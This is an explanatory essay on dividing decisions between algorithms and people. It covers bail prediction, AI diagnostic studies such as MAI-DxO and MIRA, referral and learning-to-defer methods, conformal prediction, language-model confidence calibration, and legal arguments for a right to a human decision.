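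Removing the power to override would therefore have improved the decisions of nine judges in ten and worsened those of the rest. A court that could identify the judges who override well would do better to let them continue than to automate every decision, but it would need years of outcomes to tell skill from luck.

Removing judges would also make the algorithm harder to test. Kleinberg and colleagues could evaluate their model only because judges disagreed, so some released people whom others would have jailed. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) concludes that a hiring algorithm trained on past decisions can remove human bias only if those decisions were noisy enough, and otherwise preserves the bias or makes it worse. If one program jailed every defendant of a certain kind, nobody would see how any of them behaved on release, and its error could last indefinitely.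 A fully automated court would need to release a few such defendants at random to find out, which would be hard to defend to anyone they then harmed.

### Diagnosis

A bail model weighs facts that people have recorded, but some medical systems now select which facts to collect. Microsoft's MAI-DxO selects questions about a patient's history, orders tests and updates its hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

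*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, another picks tests to tell them apart, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth questions the cost of tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

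MAI-DxO was tested on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them for difficulty and teaching value. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working on its own, suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

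Microsoft published a newer version of the study in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Two other studies from 2026 used hospital records. One tested OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, on emergency cases from a Boston hospital, and Reason magazine reports its results. The other, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), tested a system called MIRA on emergency patients with one of eight conditions.

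| Test | Machine correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, very hard published cases | 83% | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |
| o1, emergency cases at first assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50% (two doctors) |
| MIRA, emergency cases | 87.8% | 78.1% |

The first row exaggerates the machine's advantage over real medical care. The doctors were generalists working alone. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. The early version of the study also barred doctors from looking anything up. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches. Looking things up helped them considerably but left most of the gap.

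Simulated cases also give the machine unusually clear information. In Nori and colleagues' version, the model holding the case file gave clear answers and generated a plausible result for any test missing from the file. Real patients forget things and contradict themselves. The doctors got the same answers, but only in a text chat, so they could not see whether a patient looked grey or was holding their side.

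The o1 study partly answers this objection because it used the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers graded diagnoses at three points, from first assessment to admission. The machine's lead was largest at first assessment, when the record held the least information. Even so, hospital staff had already examined the patient and written down what mattered.

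MIRA did more of the work itself, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and prescribing treatment inside a copy of a hospital record system. The patient was a language model that answered from a real patient's notes. On 311 matched cases, MIRA got about 273 diagnoses right and a group of four board-certified doctors got about 243. If those doctors had replaced every MIRA diagnosis they disagreed with, the number of correct diagnoses would have fallen by about 30.

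Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA with doctors using a chat window, but only on patients whose diagnosis on admission from the emergency department matched the final one. They excluded patients admitted under a completely different diagnosis, so the doctors who originally treated the remaining patients had already reached the right diagnosis. The study also covers only eight diagnoses, and MIRA's accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia.

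In a test on 80 constructed cases, MIRA admitted every patient who needed a bed, but it also admitted six of the 20 patients with a blood clot in the lung who could safely have gone home. That error is forgivable for one patient, but a hospital that repeated it with every such patient would soon run short of beds. Ferber and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when they changed the patient's sex. The drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it may be due to chance, but if it is real, the system would repeat the error everywhere it was used.

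### Cost and access

The studies above compare the machine with a doctor, but many people have no doctor to see. Dominic King, who works on health at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in healthcare is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and supply, Сизов reports. On this view, if a clinician must check every output, the machine can serve only as many patients as clinicians can handle.

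Suppose a clinic's doctor can see 30 patients a day and 40 turn up. If a machine that is right 80% of the time sees the other ten, eight get a correct diagnosis they would otherwise have missed, and two get a wrong one. This is worthwhile if the machine does more good for the eight than harm to the two, even if it is no better than the doctor. Whether it does depends on the illness. Patients wrongly told that a rash is harmless are probably no worse off than if nobody had seen them, but patients wrongly told to stop taking a heart drug could die.

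Nori and colleagues put the machine's computing cost at about 15 cents a case, while the doctors in their study spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. One version of MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as the doctors and ordered about $2,400 of tests and visits per case, compared with their $2,963. These are American prices for rare diseases, so the savings on ordinary patients could be quite different.

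Blackstone uses similar arithmetic against the popular compromise of having AI do the paperwork while radiologists keep reading the scans. A radiologist who reads 15,000 studies a year and misses something in 4% of them makes 600 errors. With the paperwork gone, the same radiologist might read 20,000 and make 800. Blackstone counts the extra 200 errors as harm. But if nobody would otherwise have read the extra 5,000 scans, the radiologist has also read 4,800 more correctly, and those patients are better off. The access argument supports anything that gets more scans read, including a faster human, as long as the error rate does not rise too much.

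The argument matters most for people who cannot get a doctor's appointment, but it has the least evidence for them. These people mostly have common complaints, and many have nothing seriously wrong. Nori and colleagues' benchmark contained no healthy patients, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease in someone who is healthy. Most of the women recalled in the MASAI trial were healthy, and a diagnostic system used by millions of mostly healthy people could likewise send so many of them to clinics with false alarms that waits for appointments grow longer.

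### Who would remove the clinician

Few of the researchers behind this evidence want to remove the doctor now. Ferber and colleagues write that medical agents should not currently replace professionals, and they expect the first real uses to be narrow tasks under a doctor's review. Reason quotes Peter Brodeur, an author of the o1 study, as saying that "humans should be the ultimate baseline". In another 2026 study, published in *JAMA Network Open*, Rao and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready to make clinical decisions alone. The study found that the models settled on a diagnosis too early when several were possible, according to M3 Global Research, a market research company.

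The paper on *DxDirector*, a medical language model, objects that existing models only assist with parts of a diagnosis and leave doctors with a heavy workload. It proposes that the model drive the whole process, starting from a patient's vague first complaint. Blackstone wants software to read every mammogram first and radiologists to concentrate on the hard ones, but the Swedish trial behind that proposal kept at least one radiologist on every examination. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, writing in Reason, wants AI to do more to assist doctors and criticises laws that restrict it, such as Nevada's ban on AI systems providing mental health care.

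The evidence for removing a person is strongest for predictions from recorded facts, such as whether a defendant will return to court, when the model has outperformed the people it would replace. The evidence on diagnosis covers patients who were already ill enough to reach a hospital or have their case published in a medical journal. None of these studies let a machine treat real patients on its own and tracked their outcomes. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a clinical study of MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could show how the system performs on people who turn out to have nothing wrong.

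## The case for dividing the work between machine and person

Supporters of dividing the work accept one side's point that machines make mistakes that look right, and the other's that people who check good machines spoil some right answers. But many cases are easy, so the machine could decide those alone and pass the rest to a person, an arrangement called referral. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of Facebook, where an algorithm filters out posts that obviously break the rules and human moderators screen the others. The German company Vara has built a triage tool for mammograms on the same idea.

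Nobody reviews the cases that the machine keeps, so those decisions are fully automated. Whether that is safe depends on how well the system chooses which cases to send to a person.

### The reject option

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow of IBM studied the reject option in a 1970 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977). With this option, the machine can withhold its answer and send the case for a rescan or manual inspection. It estimates the probability of each possible answer and accepts the most probable one if that probability is at least 1 − *t*, where *t* is a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it rejects the case. Chow showed that no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections, provided the probabilities are correct.

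The threshold *t* is also the chance of error in a borderline case. At *t* = 10%, ten borderline cases contain one error on average, so referring them removes one error and sends nine correct answers to a person. At *t* = 1%, removing one error takes a hundred referrals.

Chow worked through an example with two equally common classes whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. His formulas give these figures when the curves are three standard deviations apart:

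| Confidence required | Cases referred | Cases the machine decides | Errors among the cases it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 21% | 79% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 30% | 70% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 51% | 49% | 0.25% |

Referring the first 21% of cases removes about one machine error for every four referrals. Raising the requirement from 95% to 99% means referring another 22% of cases, but removes only about one error for every 40 referrals. A hospital that wants almost no machine errors may therefore be able to automate fewer than half of its cases.

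Real systems only estimate the probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, so that a system might need more confidence to classify a patient as "healthy" than as having "cancer".

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case. One is ambiguity, as when a small tumour and a harmless cyst look the same on a scan. More training images would not separate them, though a biopsy might. The other is novelty, when a case is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. Chow's rule is designed for ambiguity. A classifier may be confident about a novel case, so catching one usually takes a separate filter that compares each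 new case with the training data.

### The referral rule

The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is right about a case, *L* the cost of an error, *h* the cost of a review, and *q* the chance that the person gets that case wrong. If the machine decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If a person decides, the cost is *h* for the review plus an expected *qL* for the person's own mistakes. The machine should therefore decide alone when:

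**(1 − p)L < h + qL**

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives *p* > 1 − *q* − *h*/*L*.

Suppose an error costs $10,000, a review costs $20 and the person is wrong 3% of the time. Sending a case to the person then has an expected cost of $20 plus 3% of $10,000, or $320. If the machine is 95% likely to be right, letting it decide alone has an expected cost of $500, so it should refer the case. At 98% the expected cost is $200, so it should decide alone. The threshold is 96.8% confidence, because a 3.2% chance of error also has an expected cost of $320.

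In this example, the person's error rate matters much more than the fee. Free reviews would raise the threshold only to 97%. A reviewer who never made a mistake would raise it to 99.8%, and one who was wrong 10% of the time would lower it to 89.8%.

This is Chow's rule with *t* set to *q* + *h*/*L*. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a cost of the same form, with a weight on the expert's error and a fixed penalty for consulting the expert.

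The rule depends on the person's error rate on the case in question, which may be far from their average. Suppose the machine is 95% confident about each of two scans. Radiologists misread scans like the first 1% of the time and scans like the second 20% of the time. Referring the first has an expected cost of $120, compared with $500 for letting the machine decide. Referring the second has an expected cost of $2,020, so the machine should decide that one.

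### Learning to defer

Mozannar and Sontag's method uses past cases to learn when the expert does better than the machine. If asking the expert carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer to the expert whenever the machine's most probable answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. To learn that rule, the method gives a neural network one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible answers. Each training example includes the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training pushes up the network's output for the correct answer and, if the expert was right, also pushes up "defer". In use, the system follows whichever output is highest.

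A single network can specialise because it learns both tasks. If experts already handle the most common kind of case perfectly, a small network does better by concentrating on the other kinds.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that their training method is consistent, meaning it would find the best possible rule given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. The proof gives no guarantee for a hospital with a few thousand records.

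They tested the method on small photographs of cats, horses and other things, with a simulated person whose answers came from labels that real people had given. The simulated person alone was right 95.2% of the time. The machine classified 52% of the photographs itself and was right on 99.2% of those, and the combined system was right on 96.3% of all the photographs. An older method, which estimates the machine's confidence and the person's confidence separately and picks the higher, reached only 95.1%, no better than leaving all the work to the person.

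Dividing the work can also make a system less fair, because even a fair reviewer cannot correct unfair decisions on cases they never see. In a test on tweets, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless posts was 22.6 percentage points higher for posts in African-American English. For one simulated reviewer, the gap was only 3 points. When the older method divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 44.9 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better.

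Later papers, many of them cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), extend the method to handle several experts, workload limits, and data that changes over time.

### Adding referral to a finished system

A hospital usually cannot retrain the diagnostic software it buys. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), later published in *Nature Medicine*, introduces CoDoC, a system designed to work without changing that software. For each of a set of past cases, CoDoC needs the software's confidence score, the true diagnosis and the clinicians' decision. It estimates how often the software and the clinicians are right at each score, smoothing across neighbouring scores so that a few odd cases don't distort the result. Whoever sets it up chooses how much a missed disease counts relative to a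 false alarm. CoDoC then refers cases with scores in the range where clinicians do better, and clinicians read them without the software's help.

Dvijotham and colleagues used UK breast screening data to compare CoDoC with the usual process, in which two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives, found as many cancers, and reduced human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

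Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using X-rays from Bangladesh, and it improved three of them. To find out whether any referral rule based on confidence could have helped the other two, they let the rule use up to ten separate ranges of scores and tuned it on the same cases they used to test it. Even with that unfair advantage, the rule brought almost no improvement. Those two systems were already much better than the radiologists, and their scores did not identify the cases in which a radiologist would have done better.

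The rule is optimal if the estimates from past cases are right, but they may not be. The study was also a simulation that combined the software's scores with decisions clinicians had already made, so no patient's care depended on CoDoC.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of plausible answers instead of one, with a guarantee that the list contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

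*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the usual procedure. A hospital sets aside, say, 500 cases that have known diagnoses and weren't used to train the model. For each case, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. For a 90% guarantee, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 451st (90% of 501, rounded up). If that score is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 20% for tuberculosis and 10% for neither, the list contains pneumonia and tuberculosis.

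These lists contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, even if the model is bad, as long as new patients come from the same population as the 500. A poor model produces long lists. The hospital could accept the machine's diagnosis when the list has one entry and refer the patient to a doctor when it has more.

But the 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 patients get a list with one entry. The guarantee allows 100 wrong lists, and all of them could be among those 800. The machine would then be wrong in 12.5% of the cases it decided. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, the only way to guarantee coverage for every kind of case is to list every possible answer.

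Angelopoulos and Bates describe another guarantee that suits referral better. The hospital starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it in steps, each time calculating a cautious upper estimate of the error rate among the cases above the threshold. It stops before that estimate exceeds the limit it has set. The error rate among the decisions the machine keeps will then stay within that limit unless the calibration cases happened to produce unusually few errors, and the hospital can choose how small to make that risk.

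Both guarantees can fail when the population changes. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of software calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then used where only 5% of patients are infants. If the hospital knows how the mix has changed, it can reweight the calibration cases to match. If the change is gradual and unknown, it can give more weight to recent cases, but nobody knows exactly how much of the guarantee still holds. Keeping the old threshold may not help much. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) reports that first attempts to use a fixed threshold on changing data brought no significant improvement.

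### Does the machine know when it is likely to be wrong?

The referral rule treats the machine's stated confidence as its real chance of being right, so the confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. The confidence also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. A program that gave every woman in the MASAI trial a 0.8% chance of cancer would be well calibrated but would not help decide which mammograms to refer.

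Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 language models on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long seen in people.

In one set of questions, the models had to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. They also estimated the probability that their guess was within a certain number of years of the truth, which the researchers could check against US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%.

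This pattern leads the machine to keep hard cases that it should refer and to refer easy ones that it could have handled. In the worked example, if a model states 97% confidence but is right 90% of the time, each case it keeps has an expected cost of $1,000, compared with $320 if a person had handled it.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the life-expectancy questions. The correlation between their stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. The other models also rounded 91.4% of their confidence figures to a multiple of 5%. A model that always rounds this way can pass a 96.8% threshold only by claiming to be 100% certain.

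ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. These included some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01, so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and admitted to only 25% confidence would average 0.1875.

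| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question | 0.105 |
| Guessing at 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated either about 25% confidence or between 80% and 100% on nearly every question. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so the differences between models partly reflect ability. Even so, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and a buyer cannot assume that a newer model is better calibrated. Stronger models than any of these are now available, and both studies found that more reasoning tended to go with better calibration.

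*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Referring low-confidence cases to a person would then be almost useless, because hardly any case would fall below the threshold.

Models' internal activity may indicate their accuracy better than the confidence they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in this activity that was almost unrelated to stated confidence. Adjusting the activity so that stated confidence followed the signal made calibration much better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to state better confidence levels before its main reinforcement training,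 and reports improvements across 16 benchmarks. Overconfidence therefore looks like a problem developers can reduce, which strengthens the case for referral over time.

The improvements may not last when the cases change. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models learn how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. It cites evidence that even when a model's self-assessment is informative on familiar questions, it is less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

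Image classifiers have a similar problem. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied a mammogram classifier to patients from a US screening centre that had not contributed to its training, its accuracy clearly fell. They retuned CoDoC's referral rule on cases from that centre but left the classifier unchanged. The combined system found 56.9% of cancers, compared with 50.0% for the radiologists and 48.3% for the classifier alone, without a significant loss of specificity. Retuning on as few as 40 local cases was enough to outperform both the radiologists and the classifier, but someone at the new centre must first collect local cases with known diagnoses. If an existing centre changes its scanner and nobody retunes the rule, the machine may keep deciding cases that it should now refer.

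### Confident errors and difficult cases

Referral cannot catch an error that the machine makes with high confidence, because a person sees only the cases where its confidence is low. The network that learned to recognise the mark of a portable X-ray machine could be 99% confident in a wrong answer based on that mark rather than on the patient's lungs. A novelty filter might also miss the error, since the image could look ordinary.

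The rule allows some confident errors. If a calibrated machine decides 10,000 cases at 98% confidence, about 200 will be wrong, which would cost $2 million on the figures above. Sending all 10,000 to a person would cost $3.2 million. But if the machine is right only 90% of the time when it reports 98% confidence, its errors would cost $10 million, and no reviewer would see them.

The obvious remedy is to audit a random sample of the cases the machine handles alone. In a sample of 100, an auditor would expect about two errors if the 98% accuracy figure is right and about ten if the true figure is 90%, so even a small audit would probably reveal a gap that large. It would be much less likely to reveal an error confined to patients with a rare implant, and it works only if the auditor can determine the correct answer.

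Referral also changes which cases people see. In Mozannar and Sontag's photograph test, the published figures imply that the simulated person was right on about 93% of the referred photographs, compared with 95.2% of all photographs, so the referred ones were harder for the person too. A hospital that used its radiologists' average error rate for *q* would therefore set the threshold too high and refer some cases that the machine handles better.

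Hard cases also take longer. If the machine refers 20% of cases and each takes three times as long as the average case, reviewers save 40% of their time instead of 80%. Reviewers will see some kinds of referred case only once or twice a year, which makes *q* both high and hard to measure for those cases. Reviewers who no longer see routine cases may also lose some of their skill. Simulations such as CoDoC's don't capture these effects, because the clinicians made their decisions while reading a mix of hard and easy cases.

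Some cases should not be sent to a person. Suppose the machine has only a 60% chance of being right about a scan, but radiologists misread scans like it 45% of the time. On the earlier figures, the machine's decision has an expected cost of $4,000 and the radiologist's costs $4,520, so under the rule the machine should decide. But if a $500 biopsy is wrong only 2% of the time, its total expected cost is $700, and the patient should go straight to the biopsy.

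## The case for a human decision however accurate the machine

Counting errors could, in principle, settle the dispute between the three positions discussed so far. Some people would keep a human decision even if it led to more errors. In the earlier worked example, human review of the more accurate machine added 148 errors per 10,000 decisions, so anyone who still wants that review has to explain why the extra errors are worth accepting.

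*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles for a person in an automated process, and correcting mistakes is only one of them. The person might also justify the decision, protect the dignity of whoever it affects, take the blame, or slow the process down. The three legal scholars disagree about which decisions to delegate, but they agree that lawmakers often add a person without saying what the person is for.

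They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software is fast but brittle and people are slow but flexible, so they combine the two and expect the best of both. They may get a process as slow as a person and as inflexible as a program. What a person needs also depends on their role, since someone who hears an applicant's side needs to meet the applicant, while someone who takes the blame for a system ought to have some power over it.

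### Someone to answer for the outcome

Nobody can sue, sack or shame a program. In an address to a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life on 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) opposed giving AI systems legal personality because he said it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity. If an official signs each decision, the person harmed can at least identify someone to hold responsible.

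But the official who signs may have had little control over the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots took over with unreliable readings and stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take control when flying was especially difficult.

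A later case is less clear-cut. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had also relied on one person to stay alert for hours while the car drove.

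A bank or hospital could create the same arrangement by giving a reviewer thirty seconds per case and no access to the file. By signing, the reviewer would become the person to blame for errors they had no means to prevent. The accountability argument therefore supports human review only when the reviewer has real authority over the outcome.

Critics reply that making the deployer liable would serve the purpose better. If an insurer has to pay for every wrongful refusal, whether or not an employee approved it, the patient can sue a party that is able to pay. The insurer also has a reason to prevent errors by whatever method works, with or without a human reviewer. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes a similar shift in liability, from the person in the loop to the people who make choices about the product.

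The same article explains why existing law often falls short of this. Contracts limit what AI suppliers owe, and the origin of a harm can be hard to trace, so injured people are less likely to recover anything. Governments, which make many of these decisions, often have some immunity from claims. Deployer liability is a good answer to the accountability argument, but in many places legislators would first have to create it.

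### Being heard

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. Taylor needed to be able to tell a person what she knew about her case, because the program did not have that information.

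Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds the case troubling but rejects a general right to a human decision. One objection is that a right of appeal also attracts people whom the machine judged correctly, and a reviewer can't easily tell them from the people it misjudged.

Suppose a program refuses 2,000 applications for housing aid, 60 of them wrongly. Half of the 60 people wrongly refused appeal, and so do 194 of the 1,940 people refused correctly. A reviewer who reverses 80% of the wrong refusals under appeal fixes 24 errors. If the reviewer also reverses 5% of the correct refusals under appeal, that adds about 10 errors, so the total number of errors falls. If the reviewer reverses 15% of them, that adds about 29 errors, and the total rises. In both cases, the 30 people who were wrongly refused and didn't appeal still get no aid.

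These figures are invented, and the count treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Most people would think it worse to leave an eligible family without a home than to help an ineligible one. Huq answers that public money is limited, so a benefit given to the wrong applicant may be one that a needier person doesn't get. People with more money or education may also be more likely to appeal, whatever the strength of their case.

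Huq would rather correct the system for everyone, including those who would never have appealed. Where a rule settles in advance which facts matter, as a speed limit does, Huq doubts that an individual has much to add. But this doesn't solve Taylor's problem, because even the simplest rule gives the wrong answer when the record is wrong.

Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. Besides having accurate confidence levels, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the normal standards of its industry. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up the idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

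Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for the system as a whole. Such a right would have given Taylor a hearing without requiring an official to review every application. It works best when the decision can wait. A refused borrower can usually wait a month for an appeal, but a patient refused urgent treatment may not be able to, so for that patient an appeal is a weaker substitute for a check beforehand.

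People also need to know enough about a decision to challenge it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight focuses on how well the operator judges and pays too little attention to whether the person affected can understand and question the result.

Being heard may matter even when it doesn't change the decision. Huq cites research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people were more likely to obey the law after an official had given them a hearing, although later work has challenged that evidence. Huq also doubts that a human hearing is always more dignified. A hurried official may dislike an applicant or expose the applicant's failings in public, and some people find a machine easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Applicants' preferences probably differ, which is a reason to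 let them choose.

### Whose reasons?

A written explanation does not guarantee that an official did the reasoning. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have software analyse hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit cases and recommend a ruling. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the ruling or, if they disagreed with it, revise it.

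The claimant would get reasons and a signature, but the software would have produced the reasons before the referee considered the case. That may be enough if the purpose of giving reasons is to let the loser find a mistake and appeal, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the state owes them an official's own judgement.

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) makes the fullest case for accepting the machine's reasons. Volokh expects AI judges to explain themselves in more detail than human judges, who often issue one-line rulings, because the public would have no other basis for trusting AI judges. He admits that the explanation might not describe how the program reached its result, but thinks the same is true of people, who often reach a conclusion first and find the argument afterwards.

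Huq adds that governments already leave many decisions unexplained. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns away most appeals without giving reasons. This shows that officials often fall short of the ideal, but a claimant could reasonably answer that they should explain more.

### Mercy and exceptions

Any rule will sometimes produce a result its authors would not have wanted, and a person with discretion can make an exception. Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a fair claim to ask someone who can grant one.

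Huq's evidence on discretion is stronger. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules for calculating prison terms, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq doubts that the differences grew because judges were fitting sentences more closely to individual offenders, though that is possible in theory. A defendant assigned a harsh judge would also have gained nothing from another judge's leniency.

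Volokh thinks a machine could supply the compassion as well. He proposes a "Modified John Henry Test", named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human judges would decide the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would grade the results without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. The panel can grade for compassion, since Volokh wants "wise or compassionate judgments rather than wise or compassionate judges".

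Volokh's standard for a good legal opinion is that it persuades the panel. This is a risky standard for language models, which can make a false statement as convincing as a true one. He would test fact-finding separately, using cases where the organisers know the truth, but there is no established correct answer to whether a defendant deserved mercy. A panel can also test only the situations it thinks of, while the need for discretion is greatest in cases nobody foresaw.

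Huq is more cautious than Volokh on this point. He considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element. That rules out much of what courts do, but not predictions such as whether a defendant will return for trial. Huq presented this as a technical limit in 2020. Language models now produce fluent moral arguments, so the harder question is whether they should have the authority to act on those arguments.

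Human discretion also lets the law develop, because officials can interpret an open-ended standard differently as attitudes change. Volokh would allow for this by having human evaluators choose new AI judges every three years or so. He would also let an all-human council decide the most divisive constitutional cases, leaving the machine with perhaps 90% of a chief justice's work.

### Decisions that some would never delegate

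Leo XIV told the Academy that certain decisions must never be delegated. He warned that when the authorities enter someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, they risk reducing that person to a piece of data. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (English wording as quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

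Those two demands are not quite the same, because oversight could still let a machine choose a target and fire unless an officer objects in time. In Baum and Laux's terms, that officer would be a switch, whereas a ban on delegation requires at least a gate.

A secular version of the argument comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Huq mentions a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because it treated the people on board as objects. But under that law a human minister would have given the order. The wrong lay in trading some lives for others, and having a person decide would not have removed it.

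*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that even a program that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide would be undesirable, because its predictions would come from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) also argues that flaws in human decisions do not justify handing those decisions to machines, because judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations.

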